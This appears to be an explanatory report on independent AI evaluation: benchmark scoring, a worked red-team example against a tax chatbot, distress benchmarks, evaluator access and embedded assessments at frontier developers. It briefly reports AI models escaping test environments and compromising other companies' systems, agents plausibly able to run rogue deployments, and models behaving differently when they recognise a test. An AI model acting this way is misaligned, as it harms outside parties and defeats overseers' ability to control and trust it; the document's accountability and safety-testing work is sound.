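# Independent AI benchmarking and red-teaming: what they measure, where they fall short, and how they can serve accountability

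## What independent evaluators do, and who they are

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence systems by people who neither work for nor take orders from the company that built them. The testers belong to government institutes, research nonprofits, universities, charities and specialist firms. Most of their work is benchmarking or red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets evaluators compare systems. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. The systems tested are mostly general-purpose models, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models.

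The field is young. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that people still had many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

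### From a question to a score

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research body, built a benchmark called CitizenQuery-UK from public information on gov.uk, the British government's website. It contains more than 22,000 questions that a citizen might ask, such as "What is Capital Gains Tax", each with a response. The researchers used it to test 11 models.

An item is a question with a reference answer. The evaluator sends the question to a model and saves the reply, which a scorer then turns into a number. The scorer may be a person, a program or another AI model. Its instructions count as part of the scorer, because two people with different instructions can mark the same reply differently. If the reference answer is that the tax falls on the profit from selling something that has gone up in value, a reply that says so gets 1, and a reply that says the tax falls on the whole sale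 price gets 0. A reply that declines to answer is harder to score, because it doesn't help the user but doesn't misinform them either. The ODI measured how often models abstained, as well as their factuality and the length of their replies.

The evaluator repeats this for every item and averages the scores. With N items and a score sᵢ on item i, the benchmark score is (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N. A model that got 19,800 of 22,000 items right would score 0.9.

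That single number doesn't show how errors are spread across replies. If the scorer gives partial credit, a model that omits a small detail from every reply can average 0.9, and so can a model that answers nine questions perfectly and gets the tenth entirely wrong. Somebody filling in a tax return would much rather use the model with the small omissions. In practice, ODI researchers found extremely high variance in every model they tested, with a "long tail" of unreliable answers. They also found that giving the models examples to follow made the replies shorter and less accurate, so the score depends partly on how the evaluator words the prompt.

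A benchmark can also be very small. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a project in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Staff marked the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. One reason for asking daily is that nobody can judge consistency from a single run. Several chatbots gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations, so a reply that is correct for a reader in Cardiff may be wrong for one in Glasgow. Marking by hand is more likely to catch this kind of error than checking replies against a simple answer key.

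### One red-team attempt

A red-teamer might try to get a chatbot that answers tax questions to confirm an invented tax relief called Harbour Relief. She asks whether the relief exists, and the chatbot correctly says no. A benchmark item would end there, with a score of 1, but the red-teamer continues. She mentions the relief in passing, as something her accountant has already arranged, and asks only which box on the form it goes in. The chatbot names a box. She reports a failure and saves the conversation so that others can repeat the test.

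The attempt proves that the failure is possible and shows one way to cause it. It is almost no evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter the failure, since they don't generally invent tax reliefs. If she tries fifty wordings and ten of them work, she can report an attack success rate (the share of adversarial attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour) of 20%. But that rate depends on the wordings she chose, and a more ingenious tester would have chosen others.

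Brundage and colleagues compare red-teaming with penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's computers with its permission. Good penetration testers look for failures that nobody thought to put on a checklist, and combine small weaknesses into a large one. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill, so a red team that finds nothing gives only weak evidence that a system is safe, since the team may not have been good enough to find the flaws.

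### What exactly is under test

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. Almost everyone outside the industry uses a model through a product, which combines the model with standing instructions, filters, a search function and an interface, all of which affect the answers. *Can you trust AI?*, from the consumer group Which?, compared Google's Gemini chatbot with AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. The differences in accuracy and quality were sometimes striking. AI Overviews did better on legal and health questions, while the Gemini chatbot did better on money, travel and consumer rights, so a single score for "Google's AI" would mean very little here.

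An agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running programs, editing files or browsing the web. To test one, an evaluator needs an environment for it to act in, and has to watch what it does as well as what it writes. Singapore's government institute has published advice on testing whole systems rather than models, which recommends measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Testing agents can also cause harm outside the test environment. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had reached beyond their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems.

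Evaluators call the property they want a test to measure its construct. Much confusion comes from mixing up two constructs, capability and tendency, and an outcome, harm. A capability is something a system can do, given a competent user who wants it done. A tendency, or propensity, is what the system does in a given kind of situation. A harm is damage to somebody. For example, being able to write a convincing fake letter from the tax office is a capability. Whether the model writes the letter when a stranger asks is a matter of tendency. Harm occurs only when someone receives the letter, believes it and pays. That would be an incident, which is an event in which an AI system in use caused harm or nearly did.

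Laboratory tests can measure an AI system's capability and, with more difficulty, its tendencies, but they can only help predict harm. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, has historically measured what agents can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended. Its first Frontier Risk Report covered both questions, using access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researchers concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. This is a finding about the agents' capability and tendencies, and does not show that a rogue deployment took place.

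Tendencies are harder to measure because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Evaluators then have to work out how the model would behave outside the test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) treats this as one of the field's most serious problems.

### Who runs the test

In first-party testing, a developer tests its own system. In second-party testing, the developer hires a contractor to test it. In third-party testing, the tester is an independent evaluator, an organisation that the developer neither owns nor directs.

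Real arrangements don't always fit neatly into second-party or third-party evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three kinds of outside work at a 2024 workshop: red-teaming by a network of people whom the company recruits, assessments by specialists such as government institutes, and independent research that the company supports. The recruited network looks much like second-party testing, while a government institute is clearly a third party. The news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* counts METR as a second party because OpenAI works with it on safety tests, but this is disputed, and METR takes no money from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, each as an outsider with an interest in the results.

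Writing a test and running it are also separate jobs. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to develop an evaluation: through a government, a government working with contractors, a third party with a grant, or the AI company directly. When a developer runs a university's benchmark on its own model and reports the score, the testing is still first-party, even though the university wrote the test.

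People in the field use "audit" to mean different things. Elliot Jones, a researcher who had interviewed developers and independent assessors, told Lawfare that some of them used it as a synonym for evaluation, some treated audits as a kind of evaluation, and some treated evaluations as a kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the terms more clearly. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation operating it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

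Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) measured how accurately six commercial chatbots answered questions about the news. On that usage, it was an evaluation, although its researchers called it an audit. Brundage and colleagues think that full auditing of frontier developers does not yet exist. They propose four levels of assurance for it, and put METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach the lowest level.

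### Why anyone wants outside tests

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop covered by Stanford HAI that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Published results only partly address this complaint. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three of the most detailed reports that developers released in spring 2025 to see what they include and omit about tests for chemical and biological misuse. When a report does not mention a test, an outside reader cannot tell whether nobody ran it or the result was embarrassing.

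A developer's own safety testing can fall short without anyone acting in bad faith. Frontier developers compete on speed and capability, and they also decide when their own systems are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Even without that pressure, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and it may not know enough about the harm in question. Fact-checkers, for example, are well placed to notice when chatbots give misinformation. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, several models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity had written about the claims.

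Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems before some releases, and that the developers then fixed them. This is the best direct evidence for outside testing, though nobody knows how much harm the fixes averted.

Advocates also compare AI with other industries, and some comparisons are better than others. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* contrasts AI with medicines, but drug companies also run clinical trials of their own products. The difference is that a public authority sets the framework for those trials. The Boeing 737 MAX, which Brundage and colleagues cite, is a closer comparison, because the manufacturer had too much freedom to certify its own aircraft and commercial pressure overrode safety.

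Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, but this does not justify leaving testing to them, because it does not remove their conflict of interest. It does give good reason to doubt shallow outside tests. A company's staff can see how they trained a model, what safeguards surround it and what went wrong along the way, while an outsider may see only a chat window. Even government evaluators face this problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of its safeguards, which left the public with only OpenAI's word.

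### The organisations

Evaluators differ a good deal in what they are and what they look for.

| Kind | Examples | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | UK AISI; US CAISI | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards of frontier models, often before release |
| Research nonprofits | METR; Transluce | What agents can do, and whether they might act against human intentions (METR); unexpected model behaviour (Transluce) |
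| Public benefit corporation | Apollo Research | Scheming: covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend |
| Commercial testers | Artificial Analysis | General ability, speed and price |
| Academic suites | HELM Safety (Stanford University) | Replies to harmful or biased prompts, across several benchmarks |
| Industry consortia | MLCommons | Safety of chatbot replies, by category of hazard |
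| Civil society groups | Humane Intelligence; Full Fact | Flaws that members of the public find in red-teaming events (Humane Intelligence); reliability of information (Full Fact) |

The government institutes coordinate through an international network with members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to AISI, the network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026, covering how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability.

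Independent evaluators get funding from many sources. METR is funded mainly by donations, including some from AISI, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses significant amounts of free computing credit from those companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

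In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, though many people still describe it as a nonprofit. It also announced a new team to build products for monitoring AI agents. Apollo had run evaluations for all major labs the year before, so it now has a commercial interest in the industry whose companies it tests.

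In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and the research company Goodfire to carry out assessments from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged the access narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. No law required OpenAI to admit them. A charity can test a public chatbot without permission, but tests of unreleased models still depend largely on the developer's cooperation.

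Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has directed much of both to work on catastrophic risks from AI. The criticism applies more to what these evaluators choose to test than to how well they test it. METR looks for signs that humanity could lose control of AI systems, while Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* starts from the reliability of what people read every day, and even a perfectly accurate test of one would not cover the other.

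## Choosing a harm and defining what will be measured

An evaluator who worries that chatbots handle users in distress badly has to define "distress" and "badly" before testing them. "Distress" could mean exam nerves or a suicide plan. "Badly" could mean giving dangerous information, refusing to talk, or chatting warmly for an hour without mentioning a crisis line. The same chatbot can look good or terrible depending on which definitions the evaluator chooses.

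### From a worry to a score

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a four-level framework from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and media bias. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The precise definition is one of those meanings, tied to things an observer could see. The measuring instrument is whatever produces the numbers, including the items, the marking instructions and the rule for adding up the marks. The score is the result.

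*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Scale AI, a commercial firm, focuses on this worry and fits the four levels well. The background concept is very broad. A clinician may think of missed warning signs, a parent may think of a chatbot that has become their child's only confidant, and a company lawyer may think of a reply that describes a method of suicide.

The researchers narrowed their definition to suicide and self-harm in English conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. They divided a good response into seven parts: recognising the crisis, showing compassion, de-escalating, pointing to help, avoiding harmful content, avoiding moralising, and giving safety disclaimers.

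The benchmark consists of 718 conversations and 6,901 yes-or-no criteria for marking the replies. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of the conversations. An AI model drafted most of the criteria from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 criteria of their own. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. Three AI models mark each reply, and the majority verdict counts.

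The score for a conversation is the weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢ. Suppose the criteria are recognising the danger (weight 20), naming a crisis line (12) and responding kindly (8). A kind reply that recognises the danger but names no crisis line scores 28/40, or 70%. Across all the conversations, the median model of the 25 tested averaged 71.4% and the best averaged 88.4%.

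Many earlier safety benchmarks relied on the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a system declines. This rate is a poor measure of how well a system handles distress. In Rein and colleagues' results, the median model met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. Rein and colleagues gave these empty responses a score of zero, but a refusal test would count them as passes.

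Their definition also leaves things out, including the parent's worry about dependence, which isn't part of the main score. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* does cover dependence, in a collection of more than 800 observable behaviours, some good and some bad. In emotional conversations, the models often encouraged healthy coping, but they avoided trying to keep the user talking only 1.7% of the time. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) includes a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate, on which a reply about suicidal thoughts must offer help suited to the user's age and location to earn top marks.

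Even a careful definition can have gaps that appear only when people start marking. When three clinicians marked the same replies for DistressBench, they agreed least about whether the chatbot had recognised the crisis. Nobody had specified whether a reply must name the distress or could show understanding without naming it. The instructions for drafting criteria also contained a fixed menu of the seven parts, so every conversation got a criterion for disclaimers, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. The median model met 8.3% of these disclaimer criteria. Rein and colleagues accept that the presence of these criteria throughout the benchmark reflects its design rather than a clinical finding.

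Wallach and colleagues think that benchmark builders often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples are two popular stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose builders defined stereotypes only loosely. The paid online workers who helped make the benchmarks had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and may well have reached different answers from one another.

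A separate definition also lets more people take part. Many patients and teachers could notice that a definition misses something, even though few could find a mistake in scoring code. In another of Wallach and colleagues' examples, disabled people point out that a list of demeaning phrases should include descriptions of them as "inspirational". MIT Media Lab invites clinicians, teachers and people with lived experience to propose behaviours for ImpactBench, and requires no technical training. They must describe the behaviour, the context and the replies that would count as supportive or harmful, and justify the proposal with evidence or established knowledge.

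### How often builders define their subject

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark builders do this. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

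Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, often because the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible meanings. Therefore, only about two in five papers gave a definition that most people in the field would accept.

Benchmark builders often chose items haphazardly. Ideally, a builder describes the whole range of possible items and then samples from it. In 12.3% of cases, the builders used only easily available datasets, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Convenient items can mislead, as Bean and colleagues show with an exam written for students without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles larger ones. Somebody testing how chatbots handle distress could make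 the same mistake by collecting messages from a public support forum, since many people in crisis would never post there.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance.

These percentages are less exact than they look. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most of it concerns what models can do rather than safety. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

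- Define the subject precisely, state what the definition excludes, and score its parts separately.
- Measure only that subject. A model may know an answer and still lose marks because it can't produce the required format.
- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- When reusing an old dataset, explain its limits and compare the new results with the old.
- Prepare for contamination, which happens when a model has already seen test items in training, by keeping some items secret.
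- Report uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
- Study the errors, to check that they come from the subject of the test and not from something else.
- Explain why the benchmark measures what its name promises.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified them by the kinds of risk each could find. Of these, 170 test known risks with preset triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts that have got round a model's safeguards before. Another 33 look for new forms of known risks, for instance by using a program to generate variations on old attacks. Five draw on problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but safety testers neglect, such as models that fail on inputs unlike their training data or do more harm to vulnerable groups. Two look for unforeseen risks. One of these puts several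 AI agents together, which can reveal herding that a test of a single agent would miss.

The two are less surprising than they sound, because it is hard to write an item for a failure that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming is better suited to finding those failures. The five are more worrying, because these failures are already in the scientific literature and a builder only has to look them up.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out. This would be the easiest weakness to fix, since a builder who tested only single messages can say so in one sentence. Yu and colleagues, who describe their counts as indicative, found that 143 of the benchmarks used isolated, single-turn exchanges. Leaving out longer conversations is a serious omission when the user is in distress. In DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% on single exchanges and 68.5% on longer conversations, although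 the researchers couldn't establish why the scores differed.

### Which harms come first

Evaluators can't test for every harm, so they have to choose. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because deciding what to measure always involves value judgements. The fiercest argument is over whether catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI, should take priority over everyday harms.

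In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say that catastrophic risk already gets too much of the field's attention. Independent verification organisations are outside bodies that a public authority approves to check AI systems or developers. In their survey of American laws and bills, an Illinois audit requirement and two federal proposals deal only with catastrophic risks, though a pilot scheme in Connecticut is broader. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the government would act only on an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so it would not act on a chatbot that failed thousands of people in crisis, one at a time.

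They also argue that this focus serves the wrong audience. Employers, hospitals and schools need to know what happens when they use a system for a particular job. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside check. If developers' concerns shape the field from the start, evaluators will become very good at answering developers' questions and have little to tell anyone else. Some of these authors work at Humane Intelligence, which does this broader kind of testing, so they have a stake in the outcome. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues more mildly that long-term risks are serious, but that speculation about superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent governance.

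There are several good arguments for putting catastrophic risks first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. METR argues that events could move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious, so the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. For many everyday harms, it is reasonable to wait for incidents and then write a test, but that approach would fail for catastrophic risks.

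The size of the harm also matters, even when its probability is low. A 1% chance of an event that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that this sort of ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. That conclusion does not depend on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

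Many specialists don't think the probabilities are tiny, either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They put the chance for weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. Overreliance and unsafe use, probably the closest category to the distressed user, ranked 20th for severity.

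These are averages of personal judgements, not measured frequencies, and the ranking favours one camp less clearly than it first seems to. False information, an everyday harm, was among the five most severe risks, and overreliance rose to eighth when the experts picked the risks that concerned them most. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) keeps both considerations in view by judging urgency separately from potential consequences. Urgency rises when a harm is already happening, spreads quickly or leaves little time to act. A chatbot that is failing people in crisis now is urgent, even though its worst outcome is far smaller than a pandemic.

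For tests of the most capable models before release, the case for putting catastrophic risks first is convincing, because there may be no chance to correct a mistake afterwards. It is a much weaker reason to confine outside testing to those risks. It relies on everyday harms coming to light later, and Kalkar and colleagues note that often nobody collects information about what happens in use. Their own criteria for deciding which systems need independent checks still include how severe and how reversible the harm could be. They want lawmakers to set those criteria, so that evaluators don't decide alone which risks deserve regulation.

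### What to write down before testing

Once somebody has chosen the harm, Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to write a plan before testing begins, and to record and justify every later change. For a British test of how a chatbot handles distress, it might look like this:

| The plan must fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | When a teenager discloses suicidal thoughts, does the chatbot offer a route to human help? |
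| System version | The public app on a stated date, with its usual settings and safeguards |
| Intended use | General conversation and homework help |
| People affected | Users in Britain aged 13 to 17 |
| Method | 200 conversations written by clinicians, each run three times and marked by two clinicians |
| Failure | A final reply that gives no working British source of help; the app fails if this happens in more than 1% of runs |

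Evaluators need to choose the system version carefully because many benchmarks test something the public never uses. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that recent mental health benchmarks reach models directly through the developer's programming interface, which bypasses whatever a companion app adds, including features designed to keep users engaged. Evaluators need to define the people affected just as carefully. Many of DistressBench's criteria assume American crisis services, so a British evaluator would have to rewrite them. Results for adults may not hold for teenagers.

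The definition of failure is the easiest part of an evaluation to adjust after seeing the results. Rein and colleagues found that, in conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, 35.3% of the replies missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for getting help. In a random sample of 200 of these failures, 18% of the final replies offered no route to human help, and 5.5% of the conversations offered none at any point. So the failure rate is about 35% if a reply must include every specified step, about 6% if the final reply must offer some route to human help, and about 2% if a route anywhere in the conversation is enough. Each standard is defensible, but an evaluator who picks one after seeing the results can choose how alarming the reported failure rate will be.

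A plan shouldn't stop evaluators from investigating unexpected findings. Kalkar and colleagues ask only that the report separate the planned tests from later exploration. They would also let an evaluator conclude that there is too little evidence to decide, so that a company can't get a favorable result by withholding information.

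## Getting access while staying independent of the developer

An evaluator who wants to test whether a company's own agents could get past its internal controls needs the company's permission, and the company can attach conditions. Evaluators who study the harder questions about frontier developers therefore tend to depend more on those developers.

### Six levels of access

Full Fact and Which? tested chatbots through the public product, as any user could. Such tests are good evidence of the replies people got at the time. They don't show why a reply was wrong, because the evaluator can't separate the model from the rest of the product. The company can also change any part of the product without telling anyone, so a result may be out of date before the evaluator publishes it.

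The developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into their own software, gives evaluators more control. They can usually choose a version of the model, fix its settings and send thousands of items automatically, which makes the results easier to repeat. But these tests measure the model, not the apps built on it. Evaluators don't need the developer's interface for some models, which anyone can download, run and even alter without asking. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, while it lists its published tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships.

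Testing a model before release lets an evaluator find problems while the developer still has time to fix them. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. A clean result applies only to the version tested, which may differ from the one released. Pre-release testing also comes late. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.

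Testing a single version of a model also misses how the model changed during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's explicit remarks about being in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Someone who tests only the final version can't see that rise or look for its cause.

Safeguards can hide what a model can do, so evaluators sometimes ask for a version without them. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 2 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus, and the version without safeguards gives useful answers to 70. The first figure measures what someone gets by simply asking. The second better indicates what someone could get by breaking the safeguards or stealing the model. Neither measures how hard the safeguards are to break, so evaluators need to test that separately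 by red-teaming the protected version.

Internal documents and logs let an evaluator check whether a developer's conclusions follow from its own evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a version of Anthropic's risk report with five passages that the public version lacked, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They used similar material for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned a later report. They agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who could only chat with the models could hardly have supported that objection. The weakness of documents is that the company writes them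 and chooses which ones to hand over.

With employee-like access, an evaluator can also attack a safeguard in the live system, ask the engineer who built it what worries her, and compare her answer with the logs. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers working on alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with what people intend). Even then, staff may censor themselves around an evaluator, or move awkward conversations to channels the evaluator can't see. An evaluator also can't examine everything in a large company, and will miss problems outside the agreed scope.

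More access helps answer some questions but not others. Six people working inside a frontier developer's offices could learn a great deal about how it trains models without learning whether its chatbot gives pensioners in Glasgow the wrong tax advice.

### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can open an account, but terms of service commonly forbid bypassing a product's safeguards, which is much of what red-teamers do. A company that notices may close the account, which ends the research. A lawsuit is less likely but harder for a graduate student or a small charity to survive. Congress passed the main American laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks decades before today's chatbots, and it is unclear how far they apply to this kind of testing.

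*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise researchers two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith safety research that follows its rules for reporting flaws, and under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend accounts over such research. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help if they lose access to the system. To make the technical safe harbour workable, the company could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vouch for researchers, or at least give people a proper way to appeal against a suspension.

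A company may reasonably fear that people who want help with a weapon will call themselves researchers. Having an outside body vouch for applicants solves much of this problem, but it favours people with institutional backing. A journalist or a parent who has noticed something alarming may have nobody to vouch for them. A promise from the company also lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it, so a statute would be more reliable.

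Invited evaluators need legal protection too, because they see more that could embarrass their host and usually sign contracts that give the host more grounds to sue. Charnock and colleagues therefore include a safe harbour among the terms the two sides should settle before an assessment inside a company begins.

### Moving inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Other industries have long done this. Charnock and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and that a federal banking regulator keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal authority to be there, whereas AI evaluators have so far depended on the developer's invitation.

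The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal agents. It was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. A pilot of this size can show that such work is feasible and provide some evidence about the systems it covers, but it can't establish how well Anthropic controls its agents overall or whether a finding still holds after the company changes its software.

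The idea gained support quickly after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal testing that summer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 12 September by promising employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

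Anthropic was the first to act on its promise. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

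A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors, during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides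 whether to grant it.

Transluce says this is not employee-like access, and critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agreed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees properly. If someone OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it falls well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention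 Altman's pledge.

Contact with evaluators had already become a sensitive subject at OpenAI. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated its policies on sensitive information. It says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

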